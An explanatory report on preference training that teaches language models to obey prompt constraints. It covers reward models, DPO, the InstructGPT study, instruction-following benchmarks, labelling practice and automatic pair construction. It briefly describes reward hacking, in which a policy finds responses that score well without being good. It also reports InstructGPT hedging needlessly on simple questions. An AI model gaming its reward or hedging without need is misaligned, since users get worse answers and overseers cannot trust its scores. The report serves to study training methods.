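# Preference training for instruction following: teaching assistants to obey constraints with reward models and direct preference optimisation

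## What preference training for instruction following is and how obedience is measured

Preference training for instruction following teaches a language model to do what a prompt asks. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark the better response in each pair, and adjust the model to favour responses like the better ones. This training comes late in the making of an AI assistant, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. A prompt often combines a request, which is the task, such as "explain how vaccines work", with one or more constraints, which are conditions on the response, such as "in at most 50 words". Instruction following means answering the request while meeting every constraint.

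Take the prompt "Explain how vaccines work, in at most 50 words and in a formal tone", which has one request and two constraints. An assistant might respond:

> A vaccine introduces a harmless part of a pathogen, or instructions for making one, into the body. The immune system responds by making antibodies and memory cells. If the actual pathogen later enters the body, these cells respond quickly, which usually prevents serious illness.

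That is 45 words in a formal register, so it obeys. The same assistant, on another try, might produce this:

Vaccines train the immune system to recognise a pathogen before the body encounters it. A vaccine may contain a weakened or inactivated form of the pathogen, a single protein from its surface, or genetic instructions for making that protein. Immune cells detect this foreign material, multiply, and produce antibodies against it. Some of these cells persist for years as memory cells. If the person later encounters the real pathogen, the memory cells respond within days, often before symptoms appear.

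This explanation is accurate, formal and more informative than the other, but at 82 words it exceeds the length limit. The two responses form a preference pair, in which the 45-word response is labelled "chosen" and the 82-word response "rejected". Many readers who saw both without the prompt would pick the longer one. As in this typical example, a response that ignores a constraint can be good writing that is wrong only because of what the prompt asked for.

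### Why a text predictor does not reliably obey

A language model is first trained on a huge collection of documents to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by choosing likely tokens one after another. Nothing in that training rewards completing a task. On a web page, the vaccine prompt might come just before an answer, but it might also appear in a list of exam questions, where the most likely continuation is another question. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task".

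*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives clear examples of GPT-3 failing to follow instructions. GPT-3 is OpenAI's text predictor with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Given a prompt in French asking for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments, none about a frog. When asked what a certain list did in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate the problem but did not hand-pick the outputs, and they noted that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time.

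GPT-3 evidently already had much of the ability needed to follow instructions. Two members of the team each spent an hour looking for text that would make it follow instructions better when placed before a prompt, and the best text they found improved labellers' ratings of the output considerably. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement accompanying the paper, describes the later training as something that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. OpenAI argued that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data that had gone into the original model, too little to teach it much that was new. This explanation is persuasive for requests but less so for some constraints. Even after the training, the model still found it hard to write a summary in a given number of sentences, so it may have lacked the skill as well as the habit.

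### What demonstrations teach and what comparisons add

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step in turning a text predictor into an assistant. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains on these demonstrations until it tends to produce similar text. SFT teaches the basic convention that an instruction calls for an answer. In evaluations by Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-3 fine-tuned this way did better than the original GPT-3, even when the original's prompts began with text chosen to make it follow instructions.

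However, demonstrations teach constraints imprecisely. If the 45-word explanation is used as a demonstration, training raises the probability of every token in it, so it reinforces the word "pathogen" as much as the decision to stop in time. The model needs many other demonstrations to learn that length should depend on the number in the prompt. The data also don't include the 82-word explanation, so no training example marks it as a mistake, and a model that has learned to write helpful explanations may still assign it a fairly high probability.

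A comparison can correct that likely mistake directly, because both responses can come from the model itself and the label then marks something the model tends to write as the worse of the two. A labeller can also make this judgement without being able to write the ideal response, which matters when the task is a poem or a piece of code.

The label does not show why one response was preferred, though. The vaccine responses differ in length, detail, vocabulary and sentence structure, and a model trained only on pairs like this one could just as well learn that short explanations are better whatever the prompt asks. To learn the constraint itself, it needs examples in which the preferred response depends on the prompt. For example, if the prompt had asked for at least 80 words, the same two responses would swap labels.

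Developers have two main ways to train an assistant on preference pairs. One uses a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Developers train it on the pairs until it tends to score the chosen response above the rejected one. The assistant then writes new responses to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. When the comparisons come from people, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant being trained is called the policy, and a frozen copy of it from before this stage is called the reference model. A KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities depart from the reference model's, limits how far the policy drifts. This limit is needed because the reward model only approximates what people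 want. With enough optimisation, a policy can find responses that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared a year after the InstructGPT paper, does not use a reward model. For each pair, training raises the policy's probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, with the reference model's probabilities as the baseline for both. Basic DPO is simpler to run because the policy learns from a fixed set of pairs and generates no responses during training. A reward model can score the policy's current responses to prompts that no person has labelled. This lets training respond to mistakes that were not in the original pairs, but it can also pass the reward model's errors on to the policy.

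### The InstructGPT study

Training a general assistant with a reward model goes back to the 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, who called the resulting models InstructGPT. Researchers had already developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to narrow language tasks such as summarising. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the full mix of tasks that customers gave GPT-3.

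The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test, and assembled three datasets:

| Dataset | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | Labellers 11,295; customers 1,430 | A written response to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | Labellers 6,623; customers 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model outputs per prompt |
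| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Customers only | Nothing |

Labellers wrote most of the fine-tuning prompts because the project needed instructions to start with, and customers of the original GPT-3 rarely sent any. Once an early InstructGPT was available in OpenAI's web interface, customers supplied most of the rest. Ranking four outputs yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the reward model trained on roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. The reinforcement learning prompts needed no human work because the reward model scored the outputs.

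Constraints were a substantial part of this material but not its purpose. Among the reward model's training prompts whose features labellers recorded, 26.3% contained explicit constraints other than safety conditions. When labellers ranked outputs, they considered obedience to those constraints together with everything else that makes a response useful.

The main result was that labellers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 had the helpful text in front of the prompt. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about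 the same rate, so the models had learned more than the tastes of the 40 labellers who produced it.

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning alone 73.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the comparison stage was worthwhile, but weaker evidence that comparisons teach something demonstrations could not, because the later stages also used tens of thousands of additional prompts and about twelve times the computation of the fine-tuning stage. The team did not test whether spending the same effort on more demonstrations would have worked as well.

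The choice of prompts also mattered. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. Ouyang and colleagues noted that such collections lean towards classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

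Labellers marked, yes or no, whether each output satisfied the constraint in the instruction. InstructGPT satisfied constraints such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less" more often than GPT-3 did, and it less often missed the instruction altogether. The team pooled results from its three model sizes for this analysis, so the finding shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its magnitude for any one model.

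The InstructGPT paper reports several remaining failures. The model performed worse when an instruction contained several explicit constraints, such as "list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France", or a constraint that is hard for language models, such as an exact number of sentences. It often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. It also tended to accept false premises, and offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Finally, it hedged on simple questions. The paper suggests this may be because labellers were told to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model seems to have learned to favour answers that hedge. Preference labels therefore reflect other qualities that labellers like, as well as obedience to the prompt.

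Training for obedience also had drawbacks. Labellers prioritised helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness during training, and InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt explicitly asked for it. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team mostly reversed this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in.

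The 85% figure is the rate at which labellers preferred one model's outputs to those of another that was poor at following instructions, so it is easy to misread as a measure of how well an assistant keeps to constraints. An output can break a word limit and still win such a comparison if the competing output is worse, so measuring obedience itself requires a different kind of test. The labellers were also guessing at the intentions of customers they had never met, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

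### Tests of instruction following

The simplest such test uses only constraints that a program can check. A short program called a verifier takes a response and returns pass or fail. For "at most 50 words", it counts the words. IFEval, released in 2023, became the most widely used test of this kind. It has 25 constraint templates, each with its own verifier. The templates cover features such as length, required keywords, letter case and recognisable formats. They have blanks, so "at most N sentences" can become many different constraints. A single prompt contains up to three constraints.

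By 2025 IFEval was no longer informative about strong models. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) observed that many leading models scored above 80%, including some with as few as 2 billion parameters. They suspected that developers had trained on the 25 templates, directly or through synthetic data that imitated them, and built a new test, IFBench, to measure how well models followed constraints absent from their training.

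IFBench has 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. Most of the prompts combine a real user's message, taken from an unreleased part of the WildChat collection of chatbot conversations, with one or two of the new constraints. Annotators checked each combination to avoid mismatches, such as a coding constraint on a request for a summary. The constraints fall into seven groups (count, ratio, words, sentence, format, copy, and a custom group of self-contained tasks), and many are deliberately awkward. One requires twice as many statements as questions, another forbids consecutive words from sharing a first letter, and a third requires every Nth word to be in French. In another version of the benchmark, the assistant first answers the plain request, and the user then asks for a rewrite that meets the constraint.

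At the time of the paper, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the strongest models then available, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues interpreted the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores as a sign that most models had overfitted to IFEval, learning its particular constraints without acquiring the general skill. Part of the gap must come from difficulty, because the team deliberately included challenging constraints in IFBench. Alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables is harder than including a keyword, regardless of what a model has practised. The team's training experiments partly support the overfitting explanation. Adding more of IFEval's own templates to the training data raised IFEval scores, while IFBench scores depended much less on how many of those templates the model had seen.

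The paper also reports scores from separate training stages for the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open assistant from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 72.8% on IFEval and 20.7% on IFBench. DPO then raised these scores to 81.1% and 25.5%. It also raised the model's score from 12.4 to 33.5 on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model (a language model that grades or compares responses) decides which of two answers is better overall. Preference training therefore improved obedience to constraints, but it improved general appeal much more. This pattern fits the InstructGPT result, though the comparison deserves limited weight because the scales differ.

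Verifiers of this sort can't check the other constraint in the vaccine prompt, a formal tone, because a program can't measure tone by counting. FollowBench and InFoBench use judge models for constraints like that. FollowBench adds constraints to an instruction step by step, including constraints of situation, style and format. For the vaccine prompt, it would start with the bare request, then add the word limit, the formal tone and perhaps an audience of nurses, to find the point at which the assistant starts to miss constraints. InFoBench breaks an instruction down into its smallest separate requirements, and a judge model rates each on its own. For the vaccine prompt, the judge would answer roughly three questions: whether the response explains how vaccines work, whether it stays within 50 words and whether its tone is formal. The 82-word response would meet all but the word limit.

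Judge models offer this wider coverage, but they can be wrong because they have to interpret the instruction. Two judge models may give different verdicts on whether a response is formal, for example. A verifier gives the same verdict every time and errs only if its author wrote the rule badly. However, a response can pass every programmed check and still explain vaccines badly.

### How the scores work

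A single set of responses can yield quite different scores, depending on two choices that reports do not always spell out.

The first concerns how literally the verifier treats the response. Strict scoring checks exactly what the assistant wrote. Loose scoring also checks versions with the first line, the last line or some font markings, such as asterisks for bold, removed, and gives credit if any version passes. Suppose the assistant begins the 45-word explanation with the line "Certainly. Here is a formal explanation in under fifty words:", which brings the total to 55 words. The response fails strict scoring but passes loose scoring. Loose scoring is fairer for testing whether the assistant understood the limit, but strict scoring is the right measure if the text is going straight into a form that accepts 50 words.

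The other choice is what to count. Per-constraint accuracy is the share of all constraints that the responses meet. All-constraints accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. (Results on IFEval often call these "instruction-level" and "prompt-level" accuracy.) Imagine four prompts, each with a word limit and a word that the response must include:

| Prompt | Word limit | Required word | Every constraint met? |
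|---|---|---|---|
| A | Met | Met | Yes |
| B | Met only without the opening line | Met | Only under loose scoring |
| C | Met | Missed | No |
| D | Met | Met | Yes |

Under strict scoring, the four responses meet six of the eight constraints, so per-constraint accuracy is 75%. Only A and D meet every constraint, so all-constraints accuracy is 50%. Under loose scoring, per-constraint accuracy rises to 87.5% and all-constraints accuracy to 75%. A developer could truthfully report 50%, 75% or 87.5% for the same responses, depending on the scoring method and measure used.

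A response that misses even one constraint fails the all-constraints measure, so all-constraints accuracy falls further below per-constraint accuracy as the number of constraints grows. If an assistant meets each constraint 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets every constraint on 81% of prompts with two constraints, 73% of prompts with three and 59% of prompts with five. Real failures are probably not independent, since some prompts are harder than others. Still, this arithmetic accounts for some of InstructGPT's trouble with several constraints at once, even if the constraints don't interfere with each other.

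### Current scores on IFBench

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks new models independently of their developers, keeps a public IFBench leaderboard. In the last quarter of 2026, its *IFBench Benchmark* put xAI's Grok 4.3 (Medium) first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 (Reasoning) and MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9%. According to its published methodology, the company runs 294 prompts five times each and scores the responses by rule. The three models are effectively level, since a difference of 0.4 points is about one prompt.

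These scores are far above those from 2025, which were below 50%, but the top of the table has hardly changed for months. On 11 May, Ai2 (2026) already listed Grok 4.20 at 82.9%, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 78.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 75.9%. Anthropic's leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%.

Whether IFBench is still useful is disputed. The May post said that it had not saturated, and quoted Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis as saying that new frontier models still did not always do well on it. Five weeks later, on 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its Intelligence Index, a composite measure of model ability, saying that it no longer distinguished frontier models sufficiently. The May figures do not fit that reason well, since more than 24 points separated the best Grok and the best Claude, and the top score of 83% left about one prompt in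 six unsolved. IFBench does, however, seem to have stopped separating the few models at the very top.

In May, Claude Opus 4.7 was within three points of the leader on the Intelligence Index but well down the table on IFBench. Jackson's explanation was that developers invest heavily in training for code and tool use, which rarely improves how well models follow precise constraints. If that is right, an assistant's general ranking is a poor guide to whether it will obey a constraint such as keeping an explanation of vaccines under 50 words.

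## Collecting comparisons from people

What an assistant learns about constraints from human comparisons depends on what the developer told the labellers to look at and write down.

### One labelling task, step by step

Ouyang and colleagues published InstructGPT's labelling form and part of the written guidance, so readers can follow one task from start to finish. They removed near-duplicate prompts by checking for long shared openings, and took no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer. Without that cap, a company that sent thousands of requests for 30-word product descriptions could have taught the reward model to favour 30-word responses to most prompts. Most responses came from models trained only on demonstrations, and some from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

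A labeller first judged each response on its own, rating its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering a set of yes/no questions. Two of these concerned instruction following: whether the response failed to follow the correct instruction or task, and whether it satisfied the constraint in the instruction. The 82-word explanation of vaccines would pass on the task but fail on the constraint. The other questions covered problems such as invented facts, violent content and harmful advice. The labeller then ranked all four to nine responses to that prompt from best to worst. Ties were welcome when responses seemed about equally good, and the team left tied pairs out of training.

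The team trained the reward model only on the rankings and used the yes/no marks to evaluate finished models. If a labeller marked a response as breaking the constraint but still ranked it first, the reward model would be trained to score it above the others, with no information about the violation.

The paper includes the guidance that the team wrote for its final evaluations. This guidance describes a good response as helpful, truthful and harmless. Being helpful includes following the user's intention, writing clearly and not rambling. For borderline cases, labellers were to consider "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". The guidance has no rule for weighing a broken constraint against other flaws, such as clumsier writing, so each labeller had to decide.

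The researchers answered labellers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also favoured applicants whose rankings matched the researchers' at least 75% of the time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classes this arrangement as "extension", in which labellers apply the designers' preferences to more cases than the designers could label themselves. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the labellers'.

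### How reliable one label is

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and a separate group that had not gone through the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. The 73% figure gives a rough estimate of how often a single label is wrong, if we assume that every pair has a correct answer and that all labellers err equally often and independently. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability *p*, then *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.73. This makes *p* about 0.84, so roughly one label in six would be wrong. Under the same assumptions, the majority verdict of three labellers would be right about 93% of the time, but most InstructGPT comparisons had a single label because more would have cost too much.

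*TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, reports similar agreement, with people agreeing on nearly 80% of pairs. People don't always agree with themselves, either. In an experiment described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged some pairs again in a later session and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0%. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much better", but only 58.6% when they had first said "slightly better". The experiment was about how assistants use what they remember of a user, where personal taste probably matters more than it does for a word limit. Still, the results are a good reason to record how strong each preference is and to trust weak ones less.

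### How a polished response beats an obedient one

A labeller who can see the prompt may still choose the 82-word explanation of vaccines, because an overall preference combines how well the response follows instructions with its fluency, correctness, length and style.

Sometimes the labeller doesn't notice the broken constraint. Few people count words unless told to. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record what labellers read, and found that they tended to skip the later part of a response. A labeller who reads this way can easily miss that a response runs too long or lacks a required closing sentence. Reading less of a response was not associated with more disagreement in that study. This is only partly reassuring, because two labellers who both stop halfway will often agree while missing the same mistake.

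In other cases the labeller notices that a response exceeds the length limit but prefers it anyway because its explanation is better. That can be a sensible judgement about what the user would like, but training on it teaches the assistant that a limit is optional when there is more to say.

### What to ask labellers to record

Developers can ask for an overall preference, for ratings of separate attributes, or for a mark on each constraint. Here is what one labeller who liked the longer vaccine explanation might record under each approach:

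| Kind of label | 45-word response | 82-word response |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Worse | Better |
| Attribute ratings, 1 to 5 | Correctness 5, clarity 5, detail 3 | Correctness 5, clarity 5, detail 5 |
| Constraint marks | Explains vaccines: yes. At most 50 words: yes. Formal: yes | Explains vaccines: yes. At most 50 words: no. Formal: yes |

Overall preferences take little effort to collect, since a single ranking of several responses produces many pairs. They also reflect qualities that nobody thought to put on a rating form, such as whether a joke is funny. However, they don't record whether a response broke a specific constraint, such as a word limit.

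Attribute ratings let a developer decide later how much each quality should count. They help with constraints only if raters score obedience on a separate scale, or are told clearly which scale to mark down when a response breaks a constraint. In the table, the broken constraint lowers none of the ratings, and the response that breaks it scores higher.

Constraint marks record whether a response obeys each constraint, and they require the labeller to check. They also take more work, since three questions about each of nine responses require 27 marks instead of one ranking. A response can earn every mark and still be dull, and when two responses each break a different constraint, the marks alone do not settle which is better.

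There is some evidence that people judge narrow, factual questions more consistently than matters of taste. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working without AI tools matched earlier human labels on 81% of pairs with a fairly uncontroversial answer and on 76% of more subjective pairs. In *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), students marked responses constraint by constraint, and their first-pass agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

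For training on constraints, it is probably best to have labellers mark each response against the constraints, then use their overall preference to choose between responses with the same marks. If a prompt asked for an explanation of 50 words or fewer, labellers could still reward the better explanation, but only among those within the limit.

Some developers also make the pairs by hand. The language model team at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, did this for the small chat model that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Index SLM Technical Report*. People constructed and labelled the pairs for constraints, while for writing tasks the team built pairs from a reward model's scores of sampled responses. The team named length control as a representative success of its preference training, although instruction following improved only modestly overall on the team's own tests.

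### HelpSteer3-Preference

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, is one of the most thoroughly documented public datasets of human comparisons. It has 40,476 pairs: 18,638 on general topics, 4,918 on science and mathematics, 8,857 on code and 8,063 in languages other than English. The prompts come from WildChat and a similar collection, ShareGPT. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. The models were popular in August 2024, so the pairs contain the mistakes of assistants that are now more than two years old.

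More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions labelled the data. Those who worked on science prompts needed a relevant degree, and those who worked on code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the web but not use a language model. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with a separate option for pairs in which neither response was valid. Each person also explained their choice in 10 to 50 words.

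The guidelines are much more specific about constraints than the InstructGPT guidance. Overall helpfulness ranks first and correctness second. Within correctness, instruction following comes before factual accuracy. If one response follows all the instructions and the other doesn't, the labeller should choose "much better". A bullet list where the prompt asked for a table counts as a failure to follow instructions, which is more serious than a formatting flaw. Under these rules, the 45-word explanation of vaccines should win by the largest margin, however informative its competitor is.

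A few of the rules are less helpful for this purpose. A single checkbox covers all missed requirements, so it does not show which constraint a response broke. Labellers also weigh the overall impact of a response's errors rather than counting them, which is sensible but leaves room for judgement. When two responses seem tied, labellers should slightly prefer the shorter one. If ties are common, a reward model could learn from this rule to favour brevity even when the prompt asks for detail.

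The written reasons give some idea of what labellers had in mind. Wang and colleagues searched them for keywords and found words about correctness in 49.4%, words about clarity, structure or format in 49.5%, and words about length or detail in 31.2%. Only 16.5% contained a word from the group that includes "instruction" and "helpful". That figure undercounts attention to constraints, because a reason saying that a response "misses" a requirement would be counted under correctness. Even so, length and presentation clearly influenced many decisions.

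After collection, the team removed every pair that anyone had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, it kept the three labels closest to one another and averaged them, or dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Suppose five people label a pair −3, −2, −2, 1 and 2. The team would record −2, the rounded average of the first three labels, and discard the labels from the two people who preferred the other response.

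Agreement in the final dataset is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.890, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Much of that agreement comes from the filtering. The team's previous dataset, HelpSteer2, had a kappa of 0.878 after filtering, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, got 0.389 from its unfiltered labels. They derived preferences from the difference between two helpfulness scores, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but the method of calculation alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

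### Why labellers disagree

Zhang and colleagues examined whether the disagreements that such filtering removes are mistakes, using two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. MultiPref has four labels for each of about 10,000 pairs. Labellers preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving aside pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers read 100 of the pairs with disagreements from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

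| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

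Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and nothing in the prompt favours either length. A prompt that asked for at most 60 words would have given the labellers a rule to apply. People also disagreed about when a response should use lists or headings, which a prompt could specify too. Explicit constraints can therefore make labelling easier, because labellers can check whether a response meets them instead of relying on taste.

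When a prompt is underspecified, the two responses follow different but reasonable interpretations of the task. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described itself as a robust database server, while the other displayed a database prompt and waited for a command. Annotators could not settle which is better by reading more carefully, because the user did not say which behaviour they wanted.

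Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than labelling errors. This seems to conflict with the reasoning behind NVIDIA's filtering. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) inspected early feedback for *HelpSteer3*, a companion paper that uses the same prompts and responses, and reported that the outlying judgements tended to be mistaken. The two observations could both be right, because one person who strongly disagrees with four others may well have missed something, while an even split is more likely to be about taste. Zhilin Wang, who led the NVIDIA work, is also a co-author of *Diverging Preferences*.

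Labels also depend on who gives them. Crowdworkers gave two of the four labels on each MultiPref pair and screened experts gave the other two, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) found large disagreement between the two groups on individual pairs. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels do not express a preference at all, because people make up an answer on the spot. When they removed the least consistent labellers from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is a serious problem for judgements about values, but much less of one for word limits, which labellers can check by counting.

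Taking the majority vote removes these disagreements from the reward model's training data. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority labels favoured one response about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed. They then trained a model to predict a range of likely scores for each response instead of a single number. On MultiPref, it picked the preferred response about 66% of the time, as often as the standard model did. It was better at recognising divided pairs, scoring 0.615 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.458 for the standard model. This is still not accurate enough to replace asking several people.

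### Settling an ambiguous constraint

Some disagreements about obedience come from the wording of the constraint, and here better guidance can help. Take the prompt "Explain how vaccines work in two sentences, without technical terms", with these two responses:

> **Response A.** A vaccine shows the body a harmless piece of a germ, so that it can practise making antibodies. If the real germ arrives later, the body makes those antibodies quickly, which stops most people from becoming seriously ill.

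> **Response B.** A vaccine lets the body practise on a harmless piece of a germ. If the real germ arrives later, the body recognises it and fights back faster.

One labeller prefers B because A uses "antibodies", which is a technical term. Another prefers A because most adults know the word from the news, so both responses obey the instruction and A explains more. Both labellers read carefully and put instruction following first. If the form asks only for an overall preference, the data will contain a split vote without the reason for it.

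With constraint marks, the developer can see that the labellers agree about the two-sentence constraint and disagree only about "technical terms". The developer might then add a rule to the guidance: "A term is technical if a reader with no science education beyond primary school might not know it, unless the response explains it in the same sentence." The guidance could list "germ" as acceptable and "antibodies" as technical. Both labellers would then mark A as breaking the constraint, and B would become the chosen response.

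The rule makes the labels consistent, but labellers still don't know what the user meant. A developer who expected mostly adult readers could have written the opposite rule, and A would have won just as consistently. If the prompt came from a real user and both readings are reasonable, it may be better to leave the pair out or let labellers mark the constraint as ambiguous. If the developer wrote the prompt for training, the simplest solution is to reword the constraint as "without words that a ten-year-old would not know".

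## Building pairs of obeying and disobeying responses automatically

Human comparisons are expensive and teach constraints inefficiently, because people often prefer a response for reasons unrelated to the constraint. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, add that people struggle to invent varied, complex instructions and sometimes to follow them, so each example needs several rounds of checking. Developers therefore also construct pairs in which one response obeys a particular constraint and the other breaks it. They know from how they built each pair which response is which, so no labeller has to notice that a response is 30 words too long. Developers can also decide which constraints to cover and how often.

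Developers still need human comparisons for qualities that programs can't check, such as the clarity of an explanation. The methods below are easiest to compare on the vaccine prompt, which asks for at most 50 words and a formal tone.

### Sampling responses and sorting them with verifiers

The most direct method is to have a model answer the prompt many times, run a verifier on each response, and pair a response that passes with one that fails. Writing verifiers by hand for every new constraint would be slow, so AutoIF, developed by Dong and colleagues at Alibaba, has a language model write them.

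AutoIF starts with a small set of constraints written by people, such as a word limit, and a model rewrites them into many more. For each constraint, the model writes several verifiers and several test cases, which are short sample responses labelled with the correct verdict. AutoIF keeps a verifier only if it runs and gives the right verdict on more than half of the test cases. It also drops any test case that half or more of the verifiers get wrong. For example, a verifier for a 50-word limit that counts characters by mistake will fail a 12-word sentence that should pass, and a few test cases like that will eliminate it.

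This check doesn't work if most of the verifiers share a mistake, so AutoIF adds another check. The model translates each verifier back into an instruction, and a separate model compares the result with the original constraint. If the two contradict each other, AutoIF discards the constraint. Some errors can still get through. For example, if the constraint is "at most 50 words", a verifier that wrongly allows 60 would translate back to "at most 60 words", which doesn't contradict the original.

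AutoIF attaches the surviving constraints to real users' requests and has a model answer each combination several times. A model also rates from 1 to 10 how well the request and constraint fit together, and AutoIF drops combinations that score below 8, such as a request for a news article in two words. A chosen response must pass more than half of the verifiers for its constraint, and a rejected one must fail them all.

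For the vaccine prompt, a 45-word explanation would be chosen over an 80-word one. The requested formal tone would not affect the choice, because AutoIF discards constraints that code can't check. If a user's request included such a constraint, a chatty 40-word response could still be chosen.

The filters remove most of the material. Qwen2-72B, one of the models that Dong and colleagues used to run the process, generated about 123,000 items, which yielded 10,000 demonstrations and 4,000 preference pairs. Training seems to tolerate some of the errors that the filters catch. When the team switched off all the filters, the loose all-constraints accuracy of the smaller Qwen2-7B on IFEval fell by only 2.2 points, from 46.6% to 44.4%. Removing just the cross-check between verifiers and test cases lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, more than removing any other single filter.

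The choice of model to write the constraints, verifiers and responses mattered much more on IFEval than on FollowBench, where a judge model also grades constraints such as style. On IFEval, Qwen2-7B improved from 43.6% to 46.6% with data from Qwen2-72B and to 59.5% with data from GPT-4. On FollowBench, it improved from 52.3% to 56.6% with Qwen2-72B's data and to 55.7% with GPT-4's. Training on constraints that programs can check therefore helped somewhat with other constraints, as Dong and colleagues argue, but most of the extra benefit from GPT-4 was limited to the checkable kind.

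### Correcting a failing response

Two responses that a model writes independently differ in many ways besides obedience. *SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt for a story that ends with the sentence "The devil is in the details". One response might retell *Little Red Riding Hood* and another *Hansel and Gretel*. If only the second has the right ending, it is correctly labelled as the better response, but training on the pair also teaches the model to prefer *Hansel and Gretel*. SPaR avoids most of these irrelevant differences by revising a failing response as little as possible to make it obey.

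The method uses two copies of one model, called the actor and the refiner. Except for the largest model tested, both begin with supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs. The actor answers a prompt several times, and the refiner judges each answer repeatedly and takes the majority verdict. When an answer fails, the refiner writes several corrections and judges those too. If none passes, it corrects the corrections, building a tree of attempts until one passes. The passing correction becomes the chosen response and the original answer the rejected one. The actor then trains on these pairs with DPO, the refiner trains on its own passing corrections and majority verdicts, and the cycle repeats.

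Given the overlong explanation of vaccines from the start of this report, a refiner might produce this:

Vaccines train the immune system to recognise a pathogen before the body encounters it. Immune cells detect the foreign material in a vaccine, multiply, and produce antibodies against it. If the person later encounters the real pathogen, memory cells respond within days, often before symptoms appear.

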